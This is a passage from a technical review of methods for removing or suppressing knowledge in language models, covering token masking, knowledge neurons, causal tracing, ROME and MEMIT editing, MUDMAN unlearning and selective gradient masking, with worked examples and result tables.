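The other test used TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers, treating the authors' names as risky, then asked it the questions. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was completely correct or at least contained some correct information that wasn't in the question.

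| Training | Replies that name an author | Completely correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| SLUNG, masked loss | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood loss | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often copies an author's name from the question into its answer. After SLUNG, the model tends to use a pronoun instead. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it replied that "she" is known for writing chick lit. Masking the loss was enough to produce this change, even without a penalty for writing the name.

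SLUNG also lowers accuracy, with about 21% or 22% of replies completely correct instead of 28%. The order of the text probably also helps hide the names. The sample answers put the name before the facts, and the reversal curse makes it hard for a next-token model to infer the name from the facts. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether further training would make the model write the names again, and they haven't yet used SLUNG for pretraining from scratch.

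### One mask, two aims

Masked SLUNG is the same operation as Rathi and Radford's loss masking, but it is meant to let the model understand the masked content, while loss masking is meant to keep the model from learning it. The results differ mainly because of what stays unmasked. In the TOFU test, Wang and colleagues masked only the authors' names and trained the model on every fact about those authors. Rathi and Radford masked as much of the medical text as their classifier could find, so the remaining words contained little information about botulism.

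Loss masking is therefore a poor choice when the aim is to keep a model from learning something and the surrounding text is informative. This fits the retraining results, where hiding the tokens resisted retraining for more than four times as many tokens as loss masking did. However, hiding insults would defeat the purpose if the model is meant to recognise them.

### Whether an ignorant model can refuse

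One argument for understanding is that a model that has never learned what makes a request dangerous may fail to recognize such a request and refuse it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained models with the OLMo 1B design on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an unmoderated forum. They then tried to make the models less toxic, for example by *steering*, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

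Without steering or further training, a model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than one trained on clean text, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Weak steering reversed the order, lowering the scores to 16.3 and 36.3. Training the models to prefer better replies gave 27.5 and 38.9, but ordinary fine-tuning gave nearly equal scores of 37.6 and 39.3. Beyond 10%, more 4chan text made steering less effective. Li and colleagues conclude that some exposure gives the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress.

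Rathi and Radford got a different result for medicine when they trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained without the medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

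The two findings are compatible if the models solve different problems. Rathi and Radford suggest that their model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and medical terms are unfamiliar. Toxic language often uses common words in a hostile way, so a model can't recognise it by vocabulary alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction, describing filtering as apparently more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

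Models have a limited ability to recognise unfamiliar words. In a test with small models, token filtering made it much harder for them to tell neurology from infectious disease, though they could still tell both from non-medical text. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it refuse only the dangerous ones.

Some developers keep part of the harmful material but change its form. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with rewritten versions of harmful web pages, dialogues that show refusals, and tags on harmful text. The attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This result shows that a developer can filter harmful text and teach refusals in the same pretraining run, but not how much each part contributed.

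### Cost and remaining leaks

Filtering takes little compute compared with training a large model. O'Brien and colleagues first searched for suspicious keywords and sent only the matching documents to a classifier, which used about 0.8% of the compute needed for training. A token classifier has to read all the text, but it can stay the same size as the main model grows, so its share of the compute shrinks. The loss of useful text and the work of defining what to filter are harder to estimate.

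Companies already use simpler forms of filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developers removed or redacted some categories of personal data and scrubbed sensitive identifying details from all the pretraining text. Redacting a name inside a document is close to hiding the name's tokens.

Even with a perfect classifier, a model could still infer some facts from harmless text, as it can infer "Seoul" from "the South Korean capital". Rathi and Radford acknowledge a broader version of this problem. Their classifier finds words that express medical knowledge, but other words may also help a model learn medicine. They also warn that more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain in the training data.

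O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user or a search tool put it in the prompt. A method that disrupts the model's activations on harmful text offered some protection, but none of the defences they tested withstood this attack when it was combined with further training.

### Requests that arrive too late

Masking during pretraining can't remove a fact from a finished model. If Ji-Yeon Park asked a company to remove her birthplace, the company would have to mask it in the training data and retrain the model from the start.

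Masking is much less effective if it starts partway through pretraining. When Rathi and Radford began masking the loss 40% of the way through training, the slowdown in learning medicine was about ten times smaller than when they masked from the start. By then, the model had already learned from the earlier text.

The company could mask her birthplace when it trains its next model, but the evidence that masking works comes from broad subjects and may not apply to facts about one person. Rathi and Radford could identify medical text by its vocabulary, while a sentence giving someone's birthplace uses ordinary words and may appear in only a few documents. A developer that wants the option of deleting knowledge from a finished model would have to prepare for it during pretraining, for instance by masking gradients so that the knowledge collects in parameters that can later be deleted.

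## Finding the parameters that hold a fact

A developer who didn't prepare a model for deleting facts can still look for the weights where training stored them. If the fact "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul" depended on a few weights that did nothing else, a weight mask could set them to zero. This would remove the fact without further training and leave nothing for an attacker to recover.

Masking a few parameters won't remove a fact if knowledge is *distributed*, with many parameters contributing to each fact and each parameter contributing to many facts. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.006 to the score of "Seoul", for a total of 6. Setting ten to zero lowers the score by only 0.06. Setting 500 to zero halves it, but also removes their contributions to other facts. Redundancy makes the search even harder, because transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry the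 same information in many components, depending on the input, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim that a few neurons can be enough comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately:

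$$\text{FFN}(h) = \text{gelu}(h W_1)\,W_2$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and gelu turns most negative numbers into values near zero. Dai and colleagues treat this network as a memory. Each column of $W_1$ is a key. If $h$ matches the key, the corresponding neuron becomes active and adds its row of $W_2$, the value, to the output. The model has 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in all.

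They tested the model's knowledge with blanks, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

The *integrated gradient*, approximated in 20 steps, gives each neuron a score. When only one neuron changes, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off. If "Dublin" has probability 0.9 with the neuron and 0.6 without it, the neuron scores 0.3.

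A high-scoring neuron may respond to the wording of a prompt rather than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine wordings per fact. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. They then kept only the neurons selected for most of the wordings, usually about 70%. They adjusted this percentage for each type of fact until an average of two to five neurons remained, so the small number of neurons per fact partly results from the procedure.

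The method found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts of different types shared only 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only because they were highly active had almost no effect.

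These neurons clearly matter, but a 29% reduction would only lower an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.64, so most of the support for the fact must come from elsewhere. Scoring neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that back each other up. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "Dublin", switching off one changes nothing, so both score zero.

### Updating and erasing with a few neurons

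Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing about four neurons per fact. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from each neuron's value and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The model's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

To erase whole types of personal information, they found the 20 neurons that appeared most often for each type and set their values to zero. The table shows the model's perplexity on the correct answers.

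| Erased information | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise for other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 58.0 | 140.0 | 10.1% |

The edits were fairly selective, but they didn't erase much. The answers are single words, so perplexity converts directly to the geometric mean of their probabilities. For citizenship, this mean fell from about 3.6% (a perplexity of 28) to 2.6%. For birthplaces, it was below 0.1% before the edit, so there was little knowledge to remove. Removing all birthplaces would also be far too broad a response to a request from Ji-Yeon Park alone.

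### The same neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar by looking for the neurons that make BERT choose "these" or "those" before a plural noun and "this" or "that" before a singular one. They mainly found two neurons, one for singular and one for plural, in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. They found the plural neuron for every pair of a plural determiner and noun.

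Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which has no plural form but usually appears before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of words that tend to occur together, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

Switching off the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which neuron edits succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A shift in probability can therefore show that a neuron contributes to an answer without showing that the answer depends on it.

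### Causal tracing

*Causal tracing* looks for facts in a model's activations instead of scoring single neurons. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to design an editing method called ROME, for "rank-one model editing". Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe three runs:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
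2. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but copies in the clean activation from one position and layer.

With $v_\ell$ for the clean activation at layer $\ell$ and $o$ for the correct answer, the tracing effect is

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = p(o \mid \text{noisy subject}, v_\ell) - p(o \mid \text{noisy subject})$$

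If restoring one activation brings back "Seattle", that activation carries the fact. On average, restoring the output of a feed-forward network has the largest effect in early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward network in one of those layers.

Suppose that the network's second weight matrix $W$ turns the key $k$ for Ji-Yeon Park into a value $v$ that leads to "Seoul", and that $v^*$ would lead to "Lima". In its simplest form, the edit is

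$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - v)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. A key at right angles to $k$ gives the same output as before, and a key that partly overlaps with $k$ gets part of the change. The edit is confined to one matrix but can change nearly every weight in it, so it doesn't isolate the fact in a few weights.

### Tracing doesn't predict where to edit

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They edited each fact at nine layers and measured how far the probability of a new, false answer rose towards 1.

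At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, but the edits still worked.

Hase and colleagues then found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

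These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that one layer. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five editing tasks. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. One of the tasks was fact erasure, in which the edit lowers the probability of the true answer, so knowing where tracing located the fact was little help with erasing it either.

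Causal tracing helped identify the useful position in the text, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject than elsewhere. But it doesn't show which layer to edit for a given fact.

### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the *residual stream*, which passes to the next layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change at one layer can override information from earlier or later layers. Many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to use some of them.

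Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add 6 to the score of "Seoul". An edit at layer 6 that adds 9 to the score of "Lima" changes the answer, even though layers 16 to 20 still add 6 to "Seoul". (In real models, later layers also respond to what earlier layers add, so the contributions don't simply sum.) An edit meant to erase the fact could instead subtract 6 from "Seoul" at layer 6. This would lower the probability of "Seoul", but layers 16 to 20 would still contribute to it, and an attacker would only have to undo the edit at layer 6 to restore it.

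Hase and colleagues tested how well edits change a model's outputs, but not whether a fact is harder to recover after an edit at the layers that tracing picks out. Location may therefore still matter for removing a fact, even though it doesn't matter for replacing one.

Niu and colleagues found signs that ROME leaves much of the old knowledge in place. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome. The edited model completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with a phrase about Canada, and "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. In another edit, they changed who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. When the prompt mentioned "tooth pain", the model still recommended a dentist. ROME changed at least 96% of answers to the original prompts, but Niu and colleagues report much lower scores on reversed questions and synonyms.

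The reversed questions are a harsh test of an edit, because the reversal curse affects ordinary training too. They are a fair test of deletion, though, because if a model learned the two directions of a fact separately, removing one leaves the other in place.

Hase and colleagues warn that understanding a model better may not help anyone change it. Niu and colleagues are more hopeful. They blame the narrow focus on feed-forward networks and propose studying the whole *circuit*, the chain of attention modules and feed-forward networks that produces an answer. They acknowledge that existing ways of finding circuits cover only a few tasks.

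### Capabilities and single facts

Researchers have had more success locating broad capabilities. An attention module consists of several *heads*, each of which moves information in its own way. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four capabilities depended strongly on small sets of heads in six models, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. It found these heads with a form of regression that favours explanations that use few heads. Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly traced capabilities shared by many examples to a small group of neurons.

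Single facts may not be as concentrated as arithmetic. Millions of different sums use similar steps, so a few heads devoted to arithmetic are useful across many training examples. Ji-Yeon Park's birthplace is useful for only a few sentences, and the model can store it in weights that also hold thousands of other birthplaces. A head may also be essential to a task because it passes along information that comes from elsewhere in the model.

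Switching off heads can improve a model. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each on arithmetic, code and two language tasks. For each model and task, they switched off each head in turn, picked the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all combinations of up to three of those ten. They chose the best combination on one set of questions and tested it on another.

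Accuracy rose in all 12 cases. The largest gain was in arithmetic for SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some of the other gains were small enough to be partly chance, such as a 1.4-point rise on 1,000 arithmetic questions for a Qwen model.

To explain how training could produce such a head, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a small attention model that learns two conflicting tasks. Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ be random numbers, each either 1 or −1. The correct answers are

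$$\text{task A: } y = bV, \qquad \text{task B: } y = aU + cW$$

The input to task A also contains $U$, but the model should ignore it there. The model has only one coefficient $u$ for $U$, so its squared error is $u^2$ on task A and $(a-u)^2$ on task B. Training on both tasks equally leads to $u = a/2$. With $a = 2$, the error is 1 on each task. If a single head holds this coefficient, deleting the head lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises it on task B to 4. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random weights can concentrate the conflicting feature in one head. They present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains the gains in the real models.

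The example also shows why concentration alone doesn't make deletion safe. The coefficient is in one place, but two tasks depend on it, so a developer who deleted it and tested only task A would miss the damage to task B.

### Editing facts in masked diffusion models

Causal tracing needs some changes for masked diffusion models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared LLaDA with Llama 3, and Dream with its parent model, Qwen2.5.

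Park and Jo found the same site in all four models, the early-to-middle feed-forward networks at the last token of the subject. Editing also worked best in roughly that region. The best layers didn't exactly match the tracing results, so they chose the layers by trying edits directly, as Hase and colleagues' work would suggest.

The tracing peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. This suggests that facts in diffusion models are more distributed, which would make them harder to delete with a weight mask.

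Park and Jo used MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers. The table shows the share of edits that made the model produce the new answer. The diffusion models also had trouble with new answers longer than one token.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – | 1.00 | 0.97 | – |
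| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

Suppose the new answer is "Inter Miami". The standard edit trains the model to predict both words from two blanks. Once the model has filled in "Inter", it has to predict "Miami" from a partly filled answer, which the edit did not train it to do. Park and Jo tested this on LLaDA with edits that worked when the whole answer was blank. Revealing the first correct token made at least one later token wrong in 33% to 53% of cases.

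The correction reveals random parts of the new answer while calculating the edit. This helped considerably, but LLaDA still gave the new four-token answers to only 36% of reworded prompts. An edit meant to erase a fact would presumably have a similar problem.

### Tracing over denoising steps

Yao and colleagues developed *TimeROME-DLM*, which traces a fact over the steps of writing as well as over layers. As in ordinary tracing, they add noise to the subject, but they let the model write its whole answer from the noisy input. They then restore the clean activation at layer $\ell$ and step $k$ and measure the effect at a later step $k'$:

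$$\text{TIE}(\ell,k,k') = \log p_{k'}(o \mid \text{noisy run, restored at } \ell,k) - \log p_{k'}(o \mid \text{noisy run})$$

The method averages the *temporal indirect effect* (TIE) over the later steps, giving more weight to those soon after the restoration. For eight facts from TOFU in LLaDA, the effect was strongest early in generation, in layers 8 to 19 of 32. It was much stronger in the residual stream than in the attention modules or feed-forward networks alone.

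TimeROME-DLM then intervenes at layer 19 on every step. It compares the activation at each token with a stored list of subjects to forget, and shifts matching activations towards those for "I don't know". This suppresses facts without removing them, because the weights never change. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention.

Yao and colleagues highlight a drop of 83 in the log-probability of the answers LLaDA should forget, but the table of average log-probabilities shows sharp drops for other answers too.

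| Strength of the intervention | Forget set | Retain set | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −35.7 | −34.8 | −13.4 |
| 0.5 | −37.6 | −36.3 | −14.3 |
| 1 | −42.0 | −40.3 | −16.8 |
| 2 | −118.9 | −89.1 | −25.2 |

At the strongest setting, the retain set fell by 54, about two-thirds as much as the forget set. The gentler settings were even less selective, lowering both sets by nearly equal amounts. In the same comparison, SimNPO lowered the forget set by 7 and the retain set by only 2.

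The strongest intervention used a list of only 40 facts, all about TOFU's invented authors, but it also lowered the log-probability of Harry Potter completions from −2.2 to −11.3. This looks more like general damage than successful transfer to another unlearning test, which is how Yao and colleagues describe it.

Yao and colleagues report that the site where next-token models store facts disappears in diffusion models, whereas Park and Jo find it again. Their different methods may explain part of the disagreement. When Park and Jo traced the feed-forward networks, they restored several neighbouring layers at once, because a single layer contributes little. Yao and colleagues restored one layer at a time, which would make these networks look unimportant. The residual stream would look more important in such a test because it contains the sum of all earlier layers.

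The edits are also hard to compare. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) excluded TimeROME-DLM from its experiments because an intervention at run time can't be compared directly with a change to the weights.

### Masking updates that would do damage

Instead of looking for the weights that hold a fact, a developer can ask at each training step which weights can change without harming other knowledge. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, do this with a gradient mask that they call *disruption masking*. For each weight, let $g_u$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the ordinary loss on the retain set. The update uses

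$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } \text{sign}(g_u) = \text{sign}(g_r) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A weight changes only if the change would help with forgetting and also lower the loss on the retain set. Consider three weights with these gradients:

| Weight | $g_u$ | $g_r$ | Update allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | yes |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | no |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |

For a small step of size $\eta$, the retain loss changes by about $-\eta \sum g\,g_r$. It rises by 0.03η without the mask, because of the second weight, and falls by 0.09η with it. The mask also slows forgetting, reducing the fall in the unlearning loss from 0.45η to 0.29η. A single batch of retain text gives a noisy estimate of $g_r$, so the method uses a running average over many batches.

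MUDMAN combines this mask with two other techniques. It keeps the unlearning gradient at a constant size, since the gradient would otherwise shrink during training. It also computes that gradient on an *adversary*, a copy of the model that keeps training on the forget set. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning deactivates some of the unwanted knowledge without erasing it, and that gradients can't be used to locate knowledge while it is inactive. Training the copy reactivates the knowledge so that the method can continue removing it. If they are right, methods that score neurons by their effect on the current answer would miss inactive knowledge for the same reason.

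Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, aiming to remove either the ability to write Python or knowledge of molecular biology. After unlearning, they retrained each model on the unwanted material and measured how much of the ability or knowledge returned. They report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also trains against an adversary, by 40%. Most of the gain came from disruption masking.

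This comparison left out TAR's first step, which adds noise to the model's internal representations, so the 40% isn't a margin over the full method. Each method got its own automated search for good settings, with hundreds of trials, which makes the comparison fairer than many. The comparison used small models and tested only one attack, further training.

Sondej and colleagues also found that unlearning worked best when they changed weights in the first matrix of each feed-forward network. Changing the second matrix harmed general ability more and contributed less to unlearning. Sondej and colleagues suggest that changes to the first matrix can switch a neuron off, after which further training can't easily update the weights connected to it. ROME and the knowledge-neuron edits both change the second matrix, so the best weights for changing an answer may not be the best ones for preventing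 its recovery.

The success of disruption masking suggests that the knowledge being removed and the knowledge being kept share many weights. If they used separate weights, the retain gradient would be close to zero wherever the unlearning gradient was large, and the mask would have little damage to prevent. But the overlap can't be complete, because some updates can remove the target knowledge without harming the rest, even when they change a weight that contributes to both.

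The mask can protect only what the retain set covers. If no retain text mentions other Koreans' birthplaces, those facts don't affect $g_r$, and an update that removes "Seoul" for Ji-Yeon Park may remove it for other Koreans too. A developer who wants less overlap has to influence which parameters learn the fact during training.

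## Training knowledge into parameters that can be removed

A developer who controls pretraining can reserve a few parameters, train the unwanted knowledge into them, and delete them at the end. This requires a gradient mask that depends on the text, so that examples containing the unwanted knowledge update only the reserved parameters.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea with masks on a model's activations. With $a$ for the activations of a layer and $m$ for a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

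$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

Here $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The model's prediction stays the same, but the example can train the weights that produce $a$ only through the entries where $m$ is 1.

In one experiment, a mask let the word "California" train only the first entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of a model with 303 million parameters. After training, that entry was also closely linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the mask had never applied to those words, so related knowledge apparently gathers in the same place.

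Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge by adding new neurons to a model, routing the unwanted text to them during training, deleting them, and then training the model a little more to repair the damage. They tested this with a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing made the model worse at predicting forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, especially when more text was routed. When all the forest stories were labelled, leaving them out of training made the removal hardest to undo.

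They then trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose after they deleted those neurons. For the last column, they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then retrained it for up to 20 steps on two biology texts from WMDP.

| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
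|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology texts | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| The same texts, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deletion alone damaged performance on general text more than on biology, so the routing had not separated the two cleanly. Biology was affected more than general text only after the repair, which suggests that general ability was easier to restore. The middle row shows that the effect went beyond the 20 routed words.

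### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, moved the mask from the activations to the parameters. Blocking the gradient at a neuron also disturbs the gradients that reach earlier layers, and it leaves the second matrix of each feed-forward network free to learn from the unwanted text. Their method, *selective gradient masking* (SGTM), computes all the gradients normally and sets some to zero just before the update.

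1. In every layer, the developer reserves an attention head and some feed-forward neurons, along with the weights leading into and out of them. These are the *dedicated* parameters, and the rest are the *general* ones.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into text it is confident is unwanted, text it is confident is harmless, and everything else, which stays unlabelled.
3. The model trains on all of this text under the rules in the table below.
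4. After training, the developer sets the dedicated parameters to zero.

| Text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | all | dedicated |
| Labelled retain | general | general |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

Training uses a gradient mask on text labelled "forget" and a temporary weight mask on text labelled "retain". The weight mask trains the general parameters to work without the removable ones.

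Suppose that the general parameters contribute $g$ to the score of "Seoul" after "Ji-Yeon Park was born in", and the dedicated parameters contribute $d$. If the only other possible answer is Busan, with a score of zero, the probability of Seoul is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+d)}}$$

With a step size of 1, each ordinary training step on this sentence raises both $g$ and $d$ by $1-p$. Both start at zero, so $p$ starts at 0.5 and the first step raises each by 0.5.

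If the sentence has a forget label, the mask blocks the update to $g$, so the first step raises $d$ to 0.5 and leaves $g$ at zero. After more labelled sentences, $d$ reaches 3 and $p$ is 0.95.

The model then trains on an unlabelled sentence that states the same fact. No mask applies, so $g$ and $d$ both rise, but only by 0.05 each, because the model already gives "Seoul" a high probability. When the developer deletes the dedicated parameters, $d$ becomes zero and $g$ stays at 0.05. The probability of "Seoul" falls to 0.51, close to chance.

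Labelled retain text guards against the opposite problem, that the dedicated parameters might come to support the right word in a harmless sentence, again with $d$ at 3 and $g$ at zero. If both blocks took part in the prediction, $g$ would rise by only 0.05, and deleting the dedicated parameters would ruin the prediction. Setting $d$ to zero before the prediction raises $g$ by 0.5 instead.

### How unlabelled text ends up in the same place

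Cloud and colleagues call the effect in the unlabelled sentence *absorption*. Training on labelled text builds useful features in the dedicated parameters. These features also help predict similar unlabelled text, so the error is smaller and the general parameters have less to learn. This is the main advantage over dropping documents, where the model learns freely from every document the classifier misses.

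Absorption slows the leak but doesn't stop it. If the example continued with 100 unlabelled sentences and no more labelled ones, $g$ would reach about 1.2, and the model would still give Seoul a probability of about 0.77 after deletion. The order of the sentences also matters, because $g$ would have risen by 0.5 at once if the unlabelled sentence had come first.

The dedicated parameters must also be active when the model trains on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which trains one set of feed-forward networks on forget text and another on everything else. Unlabelled forest stories went to the second set, so deleting the first set removed the knowledge only if every forest story had a label.

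### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, in English and in a Spanish translation. They aimed to remove knowledge of Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons. They labelled a quarter of the English text as harmless and left the rest unlabelled. To imitate a poor classifier, they also removed the labels from part of the Spanish text.

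Deleting parameters can make some words extremely improbable, which raises the loss even if the knowledge remains. The researchers therefore used text in both languages to adjust each vocabulary token's score after deletion, before measuring most of the losses.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a filter that dropped all of it. Its English was slightly worse than that of a model trained with a filter that removed 99% of the Spanish, and about as good as that model's after 80% of its training. At every level of missing labels, SGTM forgot more Spanish and kept more English than the original form of gradient routing. It also forgot more Spanish than filtering whenever any labels were missing. When the classifier also put some English in the forget set, SGTM still forgot more Spanish than the filtered model but usually predicted English less well.

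To look for absorption, Shilov and colleagues measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the parameters on Spanish and English test stories, without masks. In the dedicated parameters, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients than English text did, as absorption predicts. In the general parameters, the two languages produced relative gradients of similar size. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients may explain why the general parameters learned so little Spanish.

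A second measure, *leakage*, compares the treated model with ordinary models that trained on all the English text and varying amounts of Spanish:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens that the treated model read}}$$

When a fifth of the Spanish had no label, the treated model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, here 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For filtering, it is 100% by definition.

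Leakage also fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But the team did not apply the score adjustment to this measure, so part of the Spanish loss may have been superficial, and true leakage may be higher. The labels were also missing at random, and absorption may work less well if a classifier misses a whole dialect.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment used 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels are naturally noisy, because an article on medicine can teach a good deal of biology. Shilov and colleagues labelled a tenth of the other text as harmless and left the rest unlabelled. They again reserved one head and 64 neurons per layer, this time out of 32 heads and 4,096 neurons.

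For comparison, a weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table converts each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% is a 20-fold slowdown, since an ordinary model needs only 5% of the compute to reach the same loss. The last column shows how much biology text an attacker needed to bring each model's loss back down to the ordinary model's, when training on an equal mix of biology and other text.

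| Treatment | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Biology tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model. Its penalty on general knowledge was about 5%, though other parts of the paper give 6%. The filtered models gained on general knowledge because the freed compute went to training on more general text. A repeat with military articles in place of biology gave similar results.

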